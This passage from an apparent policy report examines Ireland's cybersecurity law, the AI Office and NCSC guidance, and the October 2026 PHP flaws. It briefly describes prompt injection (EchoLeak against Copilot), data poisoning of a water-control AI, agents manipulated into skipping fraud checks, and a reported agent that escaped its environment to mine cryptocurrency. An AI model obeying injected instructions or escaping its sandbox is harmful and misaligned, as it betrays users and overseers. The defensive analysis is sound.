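Ireland can go beyond NIS2 because the directive sets only minimum requirements, but the additional powers must still respect EU privacy law. Digital Rights Ireland, one of the objectors, brought the case in which the Court of Justice struck down the EU's data retention directive in 2014, because it required companies to store records of nearly everyone's communications. Sensors on the networks of particular public bodies would be much narrower in scope. Whether they are narrow enough depends on what they record, how long the NCSC keeps the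 data and who else may see it.

The government responds that the powers will help to protect essential services and critical infrastructure. It describes the December bill as requiring an organisation's consent for threat assessments, but mentions no such requirement for sensors. Consent would not fully answer the objection anyway, because a hospital that agrees to a sensor is also agreeing on behalf of its patients.

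Ireland could have transposed NIS2 in one short bill and dealt with the NCSC's powers in another, so that a dispute about sensors would not delay hospitals' security duties. The one advantage of the combined bill is that the NCSC would gain its powers at the same time as its new supervisory work.

### What applies until then

Ireland's 2018 regulations, which transposed the first NIS directive, still apply. They cover some online services, as well as operators that the state has designated in seven sectors, which include health, energy and drinking water but not public administration. A designated operator must take suitable security measures and report within 72 hours any incident that significantly affects its service. A court can fine a company up to €500,000 for breaking the rules.

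Data protection law fills part of the gap. Any organisation that holds personal data must protect it, and must usually tell the Data Protection Commission about a breach within 72 hours. Ransomware that locks patient records counts as a breach even if nobody steals them. The Data Protection Commission can fine a public body up to €1 million. These rules do not cover attacks that stop a service without affecting personal data, as an attack on water pumps might.

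Banks are better covered than hospitals, because a separate EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms has applied directly since January 2025.

| Duty under NIS2 | Designated hospital, December 2026 | Government department, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the ten security subjects | A more general duty under the 2018 regulations | Protection of personal data only; NCSC standards are guidance |
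| Warn the authorities within 24 hours | No; 72 hours | No; 72 hours, if personal data is at risk |
| Have top managers approve and oversee security | No | No |
| Train top managers in cybersecurity | No | No |

A hospital that the state has not designated is in much the same position as the department.

Public bodies can meet the NIS2 standard early, and the better-run ones have reason to, since the duties are coming anyway. But a hospital manager choosing between a new scanner and network repairs can't yet tell the board that the law requires the repairs.

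EU case law only partly makes up for the delay. Courts sometimes let people rely on a clear provision of an overdue directive against a public body. But NIS2 leaves much to national law and regulators, and gives patients few rights they could enforce in court. The state cannot rely on the directive against a private company, because it would be benefiting from its own failure to transpose it.

### The AI law that Ireland has passed

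Ireland moved much faster on AI. The government published a draft scheme on 4 February 2026, according to Matheson's *Priority Tech Legislation for Irish Government*, and the President signed the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 on 21 July. The Oireachtas made no amendments, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed into Law*. The law was also easier to write because the EU's AI Act already binds companies directly, so Ireland only had to decide who would enforce it and how.

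Law Society Gazette's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026) reported that an official had promised in May that the AI Office of Ireland would be in place by August. The government met that deadline by a day. The Act came into operation and the office was established on 31 July, according to IoD Ireland's *AI Round Up EU and Irish Developments*. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) named Paul Byrne as the office's first chief executive. Mary Doyle became chair of its board in August.

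The AI Office mainly coordinates. Market surveillance authorities, which are existing regulators that check AI products in their own fields, carry out most inspections. Law Society Gazette's *Big news day for AI regulatory framework* reported that the government named 15 authorities in September 2025, and that they were then still working out what budgets and resources they would need. According to Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the AI Office is the contact point for the Commission and keeps a register of banned uses of AI and of serious incidents with high-risk systems. It can also run a forum for the authorities to exchange information.

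An authority's officers can enter premises, seize evidence and demand a high-risk system's documents, training data and source code. If a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they can issue a prohibition notice that takes effect at once and normally stays in force during an appeal.

Fines take much longer. An officer first sends a notice of suspected non-compliance and considers the reply. If the officer still suspects a breach, an independent adjudicator decides whether there was one and proposes a fine. The authority then adopts or rejects that finding, and a fine takes effect only when the High Court confirms it. Special caps limit fines on public bodies. The money goes to the Exchequer, so a fine on a state agency would largely move public money within the state.

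The office therefore exists and has leaders and legal powers. The appointments of July and August are weak evidence that it could handle a difficult case, because handling one depends on technical staff at the office and at each authority. The office will have only a small role in managing frontier AI risk, since only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. If an AI agent broke into an Irish portal and someone complained to Byrne's office about the model, the office could refer the complaint to the EU AI Office.

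### High-risk AI in critical infrastructure

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for ordinary AI products on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The Act's preamble gives the examples of a system that monitors water pressure and one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so a water company could use an AI tool to look for intruders without taking on these duties.

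Under Article 15, a high-risk system must resist people who try to change how it behaves. Suppose an AI system shuts a valve when it predicts a dangerous surge in a water main. An attacker could slip false readings into its training data (data poisoning) so that it learns to treat a surge as normal. An attacker could also tamper with a ready-made model before the supplier builds it into the system, feed the finished system readings designed to mislead it, or extract confidential information from the model. The supplier must take measures against all of these attacks where they are relevant.

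Other articles require the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life and to design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. The water company has to assign trained staff to that oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell the supplier about serious incidents. If the system's failure seriously disrupts the water supply, the supplier must report it to the market surveillance authority within two days. Under NIS2 the water company would report the same event to the NCSC or its sector regulator, so the authorities will need a way of sharing reports. The Irish Act allows market surveillance authorities to make cooperation agreements with each other and with certain other bodies.

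These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Many of the technical standards for how suppliers should comply were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package. FoxxeLabs' *Ireland’s AI Office Must Launch by August 2026*, a guide for businesses, dates the political agreement on the delay to 7 May 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

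The delay gives suppliers time to test their systems against finished standards and regulators time to hire. But water and energy companies can spend another 16 months installing AI that does not have to meet Article 15. Much of it may remain exempt even afterwards, because the rules apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A careful utility can write the requirements of Article 15 into its contracts now.

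NIS2 would cover part of this gap if Ireland had transposed it, because a water company's duty to secure its network extends to any AI connected to it. The two delays therefore make each other worse.

### Proposed changes to EU cybersecurity law

The Commission proposed further changes on 20 January 2026, while Ireland was still drafting its bill. One proposal would replace the EU Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 regulation that gave ENISA a permanent mandate and set up a European system of security certificates for digital products. The other would amend NIS2.

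The new Cybersecurity Act would let the EU identify foreign suppliers that pose a high security risk and restrict their equipment in the 18 sectors of NIS2. Mobile networks would have to remove such suppliers' key components within 36 months of the Commission publishing a list. The EU now only recommends such steps, and governments have followed the advice unevenly. Some are likely to resist a binding rule because they regard the choice of suppliers as a matter of national security. The proposal would also give ENISA more resources and a larger role in warning about threats and helping ransomware victims. It would also speed up the writing of certification schemes.

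The changes to NIS2 are mostly meant to lower costs. The Commission estimated they would make compliance easier for 28,700 companies. Companies somewhat above the current limit for medium-sized businesses would generally count as "important" instead of "essential", so regulators would check them only after signs of a breach. Organisations could use a European certificate to show they meet their security duties. Lighter supervision frees small regulators to concentrate on the largest operators, but attackers with cheap AI agents need not limit themselves to the biggest victims, so a medium-sized energy supplier can still be a useful target.

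Neither proposal is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, whose meetings Ireland chairs until the end of December, still have to agree on the texts. The new Cybersecurity Act would then apply directly, while the Commission wants states to transpose the NIS2 changes within a year. Ireland may therefore have to amend its National Cyber Security Act soon after passing it. Delaying the Act until the NIS2 changes are final would be a mistake, since the main security and reporting duties would stay in place and the court case concerns the current directive.

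## What has the Irish government done since April 2026?

Since April 2026 the Irish government has advised public bodies on using AI safely, prepared for attacks during its EU presidency and approved the bill that would give the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) legal powers. Almost all of the advice is voluntary, and most of it concerns AI that the State uses. In April the NCSC judged that defenders had the advantage over attackers. Part of its reasoning still holds in December, but attackers can now download the kind of model the NCSC thought they lacked.

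### The NCSC's response to Mythos Preview

The NCSC issued its statement on 13 April, the week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It could not test the model, so it relied on Anthropic's published technical material. It concluded that the model appeared to bring "a significant change" in how people find and patch flaws. Large technology companies were already using the model to repair software that critical infrastructure depends on. The NCSC saw no sign that attackers had anything like it.

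The statement also warned anyone running old software. If AI finds flaws faster, suppliers will announce more of them, and organisations will have more patches to install. The NCSC set no deadlines, but it told organisations to check what equipment and software they had, be stricter about patching and find out which components their suppliers no longer supported.

The NCSC praised Anthropic for holding the model back and encouraged other developers to do the same. It also wanted developers to extend access to more companies and governments that they trust, and to consult national CSIRTs before releasing dangerous capabilities. Ireland's CSIRT is part of the NCSC, so the NCSC was in effect asking for earlier notice and access for itself. Other governments contacted banks directly. The Irish Examiner's *Powerful AI should not be released without safeguards* reported that American officials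 had called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting and that British regulators were also holding urgent talks with banks.

### Browne's evidence to the Oireachtas

The NCSC's director, Richard Browne, appeared before the Oireachtas AI committee on 14 April with officials from the Department of Defence and the Defence Forces. Sinéad Gibney, a Social Democrats TD (member of the lower house of parliament), told him that Mythos was a risk to the State because hackers might use it. Browne disagreed. According to RTÉ's *New AI model not a risk to State*, he said "the issue is that Anthropic has demonstrated that this is possible", and pointed out that the company had let important firms use the model to fix their own systems.

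His answer was less reassuring than RTÉ's headline suggests. He said that if one company can build such a model, others can too, and restricting Mythos Preview does not stop them. Moonshot AI confirmed this in November when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download.

But Browne's answer, as RTÉ reported it, did not address the possibility that a developer's own model might break into someone's systems. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Anthropic was therefore a source of risk in a way that neither Gibney nor Browne had discussed.

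Browne called AI a "revolution" in his opening statement and said attackers were already using it heavily, according to RTÉ's *Cybersecurity chief to warn of 'vast and unpredictable' impact of AI*. He told the committee that "we're in a race". Midwest Radio's *Committee warned of AI cyberattack risks* (2026) reported that Keira Keogh, a Fine Gael TD, asked him to assess how ready Ireland was.

VideoParliament's *Keira Keogh* (2026) contains a transcript of Browne's reply. He asked the committee to imagine an attack with 30 stages. He said earlier AI tools might have managed stages 7 to 15, but people had to do the rest. Until the previous week, he said, nobody had shown that AI could find a vulnerable system and then break into it on its own. He expected organisations to struggle with the number of flaws they would have to fix, while attackers searched for the same flaws.

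In the longer term he feared an "AI gap", in which large organisations would buy AI tools and might become safer than before, while smaller ones fell behind. He said the next national cyber security strategy should include measures to help smaller organisations.

When Keogh asked for a percentage, Browne put Ireland at about 60%. He called this "a strong 2-1", an upper second-class degree, but warned that it would not be good enough in two years. He had just said that nobody had written the exam questions yet, so the figure is an estimate rather than a measurement.

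He also disclosed that the NCSC had already bought new services to deal with these problems but could not launch them because it had no legal basis to do so. He did not name the services, though they may include the sensors and threat assessments that the National Cyber Security Bill would allow. The Cabinet approved the bill's publication more than seven months after the hearing. The Oireachtas must still pass the bill before any service that depends on it can launch.

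### Do defenders still have the advantage?

Software makers are still using AI to fix their products, and more of them have had access to strong models since Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June. Martin reported in September that they had issued patches at record rates over the summer, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This suggests the NCSC was right about how the companies would use the model.

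Its other reason no longer holds, now that attackers can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Defenders with the best closed models still have some lead, but this is of limited use to an Irish department that has to use the public version of a model with its cyber safeguards on.

British officials have become more worried. In September Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK NCSC, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. For example, a hospital has to be sure that an AI agent will not shut down a patient record system while repairing it, and an attacker has no such concern. In December the UK NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a title that shows how far the agency's tone has changed since spring.

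In its April statement, the Irish NCSC said only that defenders had the advantage "at present". That judgement is now out of date, and departments should not base their plans for 2027 on it. The statement's advice to find old systems and patch faster matters more now than it did then.

### Guidance for public bodies

On 30 June, the NCSC published a risk assessment and guidelines for the AI tools that public bodies buy, build and use, according to the Law Society's *AI guidelines set out for public-sector adoption* (2026).

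The NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) describes what can go wrong when a department adopts AI. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a flaw discovered in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could email an employee instructions meant for Copilot, a technique called prompt injection. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question, it would follow the instructions and send private information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

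The assessment describes a hypothetical tax office that uses AI agents to sort cases and approve refunds. A criminal exploits a flaw in the software that coordinates the agents, makes them skip the fraud checks, and collects false refunds at great speed. This is possible because the agents have permission to act as well as to read.

The NCSC recommends four steps to a department:

- decide who is responsible for AI and what staff may use it for, before introducing it
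- identify the data, systems and services that an AI failure could harm
- include AI in existing plans for managing risks and incidents
- choose protections that suit those risks

The NCSC also surveyed public bodies, but only 12 of the 77 people it contacted replied, from eight departments and four agencies. Nine of the 12 said their organisation had AI policies and some basic security controls. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, the true share could be from about 43% to 95%. People whose organisations had done some work on AI were also probably more likely to answer. Six respondents said they lacked access to staff with the right skills, while only one named money as an obstacle.

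The companion guidelines, the NCSC's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), are more practical. They cover an AI system's life from design through development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. Seven principles deal with risk awareness, keeping track of data and models, security controls, testing, human oversight, monitoring and safe disposal. Each principle has a list of questions, such as whether staff can switch the system off if it behaves unexpectedly, or whether the supplier may train its models on the department's data.

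The NCSC gives the example of a department with 500 staff that wants an AI assistant for drafting documents. The department forbids staff to enter personal data or case files, requires multi-factor login, and checks that the supplier will not use what staff type to train AI models. Staff must complete training before they get access, and a small group tries the assistant for four weeks before everyone else. The security team then reviews the logs every month. A department could do most of this without AI specialists.

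In a harder case, a large department builds a chatbot to answer the public's questions. It puts the public version in a separate part of the network from the version its caseworkers use, so that someone who breaks into the public chatbot cannot reach internal guidance. Neither version can access live case files.

The NCSC describes the guidelines as "advisory rather than mandatory". Ignoring them would not in itself break the law, but a department that did so might breach data protection law if personal data leaked as a result. The ministers' comments in Irish Legal News' *Government publishes cyber security guidance for public sector AI use* suggest that the aim was as much to encourage departments to use AI as to restrain them. Jack Chambers, the minister for public expenditure, said the guidelines would help public bodies "deploy AI with confidence".

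### The Cyber Fundamentals framework

Cyber Fundamentals, or CyFun, covers security in general. Belgium developed it from an American framework, and Ireland has joined as a co-owner. An organisation uses a selection tool that assigns it to one of three levels (Basic, Important or Essential) based on its size, its sector and the harm an attack could do. The controls get stricter from one level to the next. The organisation puts the controls for its level in place and keeps evidence of them.

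The current version of the American framework groups security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. At the HSE in 2021, for example, "identify" would have meant knowing which machines ran Windows 7, and "detect" would have meant acting on the antivirus alerts.

CyFun is voluntary too. The NCSC warns on its *Cyber Fundamentals* page that following it will not create a "statutory presumption of compliance" with NIS2, so a regulator could still find a certified organisation at fault. But the NCSC proposes to use CyFun as its preferred approach when it supervises public administration, and expects the framework to influence the detailed rules under the new law. A department that starts now is therefore unlikely to waste its effort. Irish certification is not available yet, and the NCSC expects it only in 2027.

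In July the NCSC added guidance for senior managers that uses the same framework. The justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, called cybersecurity "a fundamental boardroom priority" in Irish Legal News' *NCSC issues cybersecurity governance guidance under NIS2*.

Public bodies also have an older set of rules, the NCSC's *Cyber Security Baseline Standards*. According to the document, the group of officials who oversaw its drafting recommended that the standards apply to every public service body. But each body is responsible for its own compliance, with the NCSC's support.

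| Document | What a department should do | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk assessment | Assign responsibility for AI, identify what it could harm, plan for failures | No |
| Securing AI guidelines | Answer questions on each stage of an AI system's life | No |
| Cyber Fundamentals | Find its level, put the controls in place and keep evidence | No, but the NCSC plans to use it when supervising NIS2 |
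| Baseline Standards | Meet a minimum level of security | Meant for all public bodies, which check themselves |

### Using AI safely and defending against it

The AI guidelines protect the State from risks in its own AI tools, including people who try to manipulate those tools. They do much less to protect the rest of the network from attackers who use AI. A department that followed the guidelines fully could still lose its files to an attacker whose AI agent found an unpatched server, and banning AI altogether would not reduce that risk.

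Browne said in June that part of the aim was for public bodies to adopt AI "in a way that strengthens how we secure our networks". But the NCSC's two worked examples are a drafting assistant and a chatbot. A department that wanted to use a model to search its own source code for flaws would have to adapt the general principles itself.

In August, the NCSC's guidance list included two current AI documents, both about deploying AI. None of the titles on the list was about attacks that use AI. An older guide to generative AI covered how attackers could abuse the technology, but the centre had marked it as out of date.

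The NCSC can reasonably reply that ordinary security measures still stop most attacks that use AI, as the UK NCSC found in November, and that CyFun and the Baseline Standards already cover those measures. But departments still need to know what should change when attacks come faster, such as how quickly to install urgent patches and who should watch for alerts at weekends.

The risk assessment does recognise the danger of AI agents acting outside their developers' control. It includes a 2025 case in which developers reported that an AI agent had escaped the environment they built for it and started mining cryptocurrency without instructions. A department running its own agents would have to watch for this too.

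### Preparing for the EU presidency

Ireland took over the six-month presidency of the Council of the EU on 1 July. The role requires Irish officials to lead negotiations between governments and host foreign leaders, which gave foreign spies and activists more reason to take an interest in Ireland. The NCSC's *Cyber Threats to Ireland’s EU Presidency* (2026), published in June, argued that Ireland's political and diplomatic networks would be more valuable to its existing adversaries, though the country would not necessarily face more of them.

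The NCSC expected five kinds of threat: attacks for money, espionage, disruption by activists, destructive attacks on infrastructure, and influence operations. It considered destructive attacks uncommon outside conflicts because they are costly and invite retaliation. It warned that a ransomware attack during the presidency could also damage Ireland's reputation, whatever the criminals' motive.

AI appears in the note only as a way to make fake video and audio and better phishing emails. Two months earlier the NCSC had described a significant change in how people find software flaws, and Browne had told the Oireachtas that AI could probably carry out a whole intrusion. The note was a short overview for the public, and classified briefings may have gone further. Still, a department that relied on the note would have underestimated how quickly an attacker could exploit a newly announced flaw.

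The note was more insightful about activists. It pointed out that they had begun attacking the control systems that run industrial equipment, and that they exaggerated their attacks to make a country seem insecure. The November attack on SuperValu's fridges fits part of that description, but no public evidence links it to the presidency.

To prepare, the NCSC and its partners held a national exercise in which a cyber incident grew into a crisis that affected critical services. The centre also shared threat assessments across government and continued its routine monitoring of Irish networks. The Dáil order paper for 1 July included a question to the justice minister about any additional cyber resilience measures for the presidency (Oireachtas, 2026).

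### What the presidency could do

Talks on the new Cybersecurity Act and the NIS2 changes were unfinished in early December. Ireland bears little blame for this, because a presidency chairs negotiations but cannot decide their outcome, and EU laws often take longer than one presidency to agree. But Irish officials were in the awkward position of chairing talks on changes to NIS2, a directive Ireland had not transposed.

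The Commission took the main EU steps on frontier AI during these months, including the Action Plan and the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The presidency had no role in enforcing the AI Act, but Ireland could influence the debate by choosing what ministers discussed and helping governments find a compromise.

### The missing strategies

The government has promised two strategies that would affect how Ireland deals with AI-driven attacks. *Invest*, part of the government's digital plans, promises a new Cyber Security Strategy in 2026. The strategy is supposed to explain how the NCSC will grow, create a research centre, and offer grants to small businesses and organisations with duties under NIS2. The grants could help narrow the gap between rich and poor organisations that Browne described in April. In August the NCSC still called this document the "next" strategy.

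The National Security Strategy, which would set out how the State deals with threats of every kind, is far more overdue. It should have appeared by the end of 2021. On 4 November, O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Micheál Martin promises long-delayed National Security Strategy will tackle cyber threats* that the Taoiseach expected it in the "coming months".

| Promise | Latest known position |
|---|---|
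| AI risk assessment and guidance | Published on 30 June 2026 |
| Updated national cyber emergency plan | Published in 2026 |
| Cyber Security Strategy, due in 2026 | Still to come in August 2026 |
| National Security Strategy, due by the end of 2021 | Expected within months, as of November 2026 |
| Legal powers for the NCSC | Cabinet approved publication of the bill in December 2026 |

Guidance documents were probably easier to finish because they are not binding and cost little to issue. A strategy requires decisions about which department is in charge and how much money it gets, and a bill has to pass scrutiny in the Oireachtas. Because the National Security Strategy is delayed, Ireland also has no agreed public account of when a cyberattack becomes a matter of national security.

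Military planning has continued, and a draft cyber defence plan was in circulation in July (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Draft cyber defence plan says Ireland is vulnerable to hostile groups*). The government has also put money into a cyber defence facility, and the Gardaí were advertising for a director of cyber security at the same time (O’Keeffe, 2026, *€2.6m cyber defence facility expected to open in March next year*).

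### Staff and money at the NCSC

The NCSC was very small until recently. It had 24 staff in February 2020 and a budget of €4 million, up from €3 million in 2018, according to the Oireachtas' *Cybersecurity Policy* (2020). The Irish Times' *Investment in national cybersecurity centre less than €14m over 10 years* calculated in 2021 that the State had invested less than €14 million in the centre in a decade, excluding pay. The centre had fewer than 30 staff at the time of the HSE attack, although it had received permission in 2018 to hire more.

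Soon after the attack, a review found that the centre had too few resources and too many tasks (RTÉ, *Cyber security agency 'under-resourced and over-tasked'*). In July 2021 the government agreed to increase the centre's staff from 25 to 45 within 18 months and to 70 within five years, according to the Oireachtas record.

Budget figures are easy to misread because some include pay and others do not. Ministers' answers in the Dáil allow a fairer comparison of spending on programmes and equipment alone:

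| Year | Budget without pay | Staff or target |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €1.7 million | 24 in February |
| 2021 | €5.1 million | 25 in July |
| 2022 | €5.1 million | 20 extra posts due by the end of the year |
| 2023 | €10.95 million | Target of 45 early in the year |
| 2026 | A "significant increase" in the budget | Target of 70 by July |

The 2020 and 2021 figures come from the Oireachtas (2021), which also put the centre's pay bill for 2021 at €1.8 million. For 2022, the Oireachtas record shows another €2.5 million for pay and administration, bringing that year's total to €7.6 million. The 2023 figure comes from a later Oireachtas answer, whose 2022 figure matches the one without pay, so the 2023 figure probably excludes pay too. If so, the budget excluding pay grew more than sixfold in three years.

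O'Callaghan told the Dáil in October 2025 that he had obtained a "significant increase" for the NCSC in the 2026 budget (Oireachtas, 2025). His answer did not include the amount, so it does not show how the increase compares with earlier ones or with the growth in the centre's duties. Under the bill, the centre would supervise public administration, deploy sensors and support the twelve sector authorities, in addition to responding to attacks.

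In 2021 a Dáil committee heard expert advice that Ireland needed to spend about €50 million a year to match the UK. The NCSC's 2023 budget was about a fifth of that. The comparison with the UK is only a rough guide, because Britain has a much larger population and an intelligence agency with its own cyber duties, and countries count cyber spending differently. According to RTÉ, the committee heard that spending should rise 25-fold, but €50 million was only about seven times the NCSC's total budget in 2021. The 25-fold figure must have been based on a narrower measure of spending.

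Extra staff cost little compared with the damage from a major attack. In 2021 a minister told the Dáil that 15 more engineers at the starting salary of €72,578 would cost almost €1.1 million a year, before employer's social insurance. The HSE attack had direct costs of about €100 million. If 15 more engineers reduced the chance of an attack on that scale by even 2 percentage points each year, they would save €2 million a year on average. Nobody knows the real figure, but it would not have to be high to cover their salaries.

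Finding those people may be harder than paying for them. Private employers want the same specialists, and Ireland's many large technology companies can pay more than a starting civil service salary. The 12 public bodies in the NCSC's survey also complained more about a lack of skills than a lack of money, although they were discussing AI, not security in general.

### Old public systems

A bigger NCSC would not by itself replace a hospital's old computers. Suppliers normally stop issuing patches for products they no longer support, so an attacker who finds a new flaw may be able to use it for as long as the product stays in service. AI makes this worse because a model can examine old code that few human experts would bother with.

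About four in ten of the HSE's computers still ran Windows 7 in 2021. Organisations keep such systems for understandable reasons. A hospital scanner may work only with the old software its manufacturer approved, and replacing the scanner could cost far more than replacing the computer. A council may have nobody left who can safely move a 20-year-old planning system to a new server.

An organisation that cannot replace an old system can reduce the danger by disconnecting it from the internet, allowing only a few other machines to communicate with it, and monitoring it closely. Some suppliers sell security updates after normal support has ended. These measures are temporary, and each needs money and somebody to maintain it. An organisation also has to know that it has the old system, so the NCSC's April advice to check inventories was a sensible first step.

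Replacement costs far exceed the NCSC's budget. The improvements the HSE planned after the 2021 attack would cost about €94 million a year, more than eight times the NCSC's non-pay budget for 2023. In 2021 Ossian Smyth, then a minister of state, argued that the NCSC's budget was only part of the State's spending on cybersecurity. He was right, so Ireland's readiness depends heavily on IT spending from hundreds of separate budgets, which also have to fund ward staff, roads and school buildings.

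### The critics and the ministers

Newspapers have pressed the government to move faster. The Irish Times (2026) warned in a 6 December editorial, "AI threat requires a response", that new frontier models look likely to create serious threats. The Irish Examiner's *Urgent action needed on cyber threats* took a similar view. Before the summer recess, the Irish Examiner's *Certainty on cyber defence is paramount* had expressed concern that the Dáil might not pass the new cyber laws in time for the presidency, although Browne said the country "absolutely" needed them. That concern was justified, as the government did not publish the bill until the presidency's last month.

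Some politicians see a wider failure. VideoParliament's *Gerard P. Craughwell* records the senator complaining that Ireland still had no national security strategy and spent less on defence than any other country in Europe. The first complaint is hard to rebut, but low defence spending is a weaker explanation for Ireland's cyber problems. More ships and aircraft would not have separated the HSE's networks or replaced its old computers.

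The argument over the NCSC's funding goes back to 2021, when the Aontú leader, Peadar Tóibín, called its €5.1 million budget "paltry" and Micheál Martin replied that the government had trebled it. Both were correct, because the budget had trebled from a very low level and was still too small.

Ministers now have a stronger case than before. O'Callaghan told the Dáil last year that the NCSC, the Gardaí and the Defence Forces work together. The government can also point to the AI guidance, the extra funding and a bill published days before the Irish Times editorial. But the guidance is optional, and the bill gives the NCSC no new powers in December. The National Security Strategy was already nearly five years late when the Taoiseach promised in November that it would deal with cyber threats.

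Passing the bill would probably bring the quickest improvement, because the NCSC has already bought services that it cannot legally launch. The Oireachtas could examine the bill's surveillance powers closely and still pass it early in 2027. Training specialists and replacing old hospital systems will take years, even if ministers fund this work now.

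## Can public bodies fix flaws as fast as AI finds them?

Public bodies probably can't install fixes as fast as AI now finds flaws. A supplier writes a patch once, but every council and hospital that uses the software has to install it separately. In October 2026 two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, led governments across Europe to take sites offline. New EU rules require manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and the Commission has promised to help repair open-source software, but neither measure does much to help public bodies that don't have time to update old servers.

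### From discovery to installation

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the supplier. The supplier confirms the flaw, writes a patch, checks that it doesn't break anything else and releases it. The hospital or council then has to install the patch, which is usually the slowest step.

Staff first have to find out whether they have the flawed software. A hospital may not know that its booking system contains PHP, because a local firm built the system years ago. Staff then test the patch on a spare copy of the system, since a bad update could stop appointments, and agree a time to restart the real one. Thousands of organisations, many with only a few IT staff, repeat this work for each patch. Some have no patch to install, because they run old versions that are no longer updated.

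Attackers now often exploit a flaw before its patch is released, by an average of seven days according to a Google estimate cited by CERT-EU. If a hospital installs patches once a month and suppliers release them at random times, each patch waits 15 days on average and 30 at worst. Including the seven days before release, the hospital is exposed for 22 days on average and 37 at worst. Patching every week would cut the average to 10 or 11 days. Even instant patching would leave the hospital exposed for the seven days before release, so it also needs defences that work against unknown flaws, such as barriers inside its network.

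### A backlog of 300 flaws

AI adds to the number of patches as well as the urgency. Suppose a public body can fix 50 serious flaws a month and learns of 100:

flaws still open after six months = (100 − 50) × 6 = 300

Doubling the repair rate to 100 a month would stop the backlog growing but leave those 300 flaws open. To clear them in another six months, the body would have to fix 150 a month, three times its original rate, and few public bodies could hire people that quickly.

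Ranking flaws by danger helps much sooner. Suppose five of the 100 new flaws each month are dangerous, because attackers have an exploit and can reach the system from the internet. If staff fix flaws in order of arrival, after six months they will have fixed only the first three months' flaws, and 15 dangerous ones will still be open. If they fix the dangerous ones first, these take up five of the 50 monthly repairs, and none waits longer than a month. The body is then much safer, even though its backlog is still 300 flaws.

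The difficulty is knowing which five are dangerous. Suppliers publish a severity score out of ten, but the score doesn't reflect whether a hospital's flawed machine is connected to the internet or keeps patients alive. A flaw can also become more dangerous after staff have ranked it. Attackers may combine it with another flaw, or an AI model may find a way to exploit something human experts thought harmless, as happened with PHP.

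### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In 2024, PHP's first external security audit in several years found one of the two flaws, but nobody knew how to use it to take over a server. The volunteers and staff who handle PHP's security decide by consensus, and every possible fix had drawbacks. Some would have broken existing websites, and others needed changes to many extensions that outsiders maintain. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months (Greig, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, 2026). The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, now wants companies that run on PHP to pay for security, according to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026).

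On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported both flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, to the foundation. Its researchers had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could take over a machine running PHP, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. If several teams could find them within months, attackers with similar tools could have found them too.

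Pearlman says the patch changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The foundation and its partners kept the flaws secret for ten weeks while they prepared it, and they gave it to large web hosts in advance.

Rumours of the flaws appeared on social media just before the planned release, and the foundation announced them a day early, while it was still packaging the fix. Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake. Early on 21 October Chainguard, which distributes secure versions of open-source software, released the fix to its own customers. The foundation complained that any attacker could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

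Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploitation had justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports did not hold up. But Amazon later reported some exploitation before the announcement, so Lorenc was right that waiting was dangerous. Even so, the early release protected Chainguard's customers by increasing the risk to everyone else.

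Rijo (2026) reported in *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* that the official fix came out that day at 13:30 UTC and covered only PHP 8.2 and later. The malware analysis service VirusTotal counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them had versions that no longer receive updates, and 85,000 had the newest releases available before the emergency. That is about nine unsupported servers for each one known to be up to date. The comparison is rough, because many servers hide their version and some suppliers repair old versions themselves. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the patch.

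### Websites offline, but no wave of break-ins

CERT-EU published its advice on the evening of 20 October, before a patch was available. In *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), it told organisations to find their PHP applications, prepare to patch them at once and consider isolating any they could not patch. The Czech response team's notice, CSIRT.CZ's *Kritické zranitelnosti PHP umožňují vzdálené spuštění kódu* (2026), suggested a step less drastic than isolation, letting only trusted addresses or staff on a private connection reach the application. Luxembourg's cyber risk unit and its financial regulator also issued advice on 21 October, according to Chronicle.lu's *CERC & CSSF Issue Advice on Recently Discovered Website Vulnerabilities* (2026).

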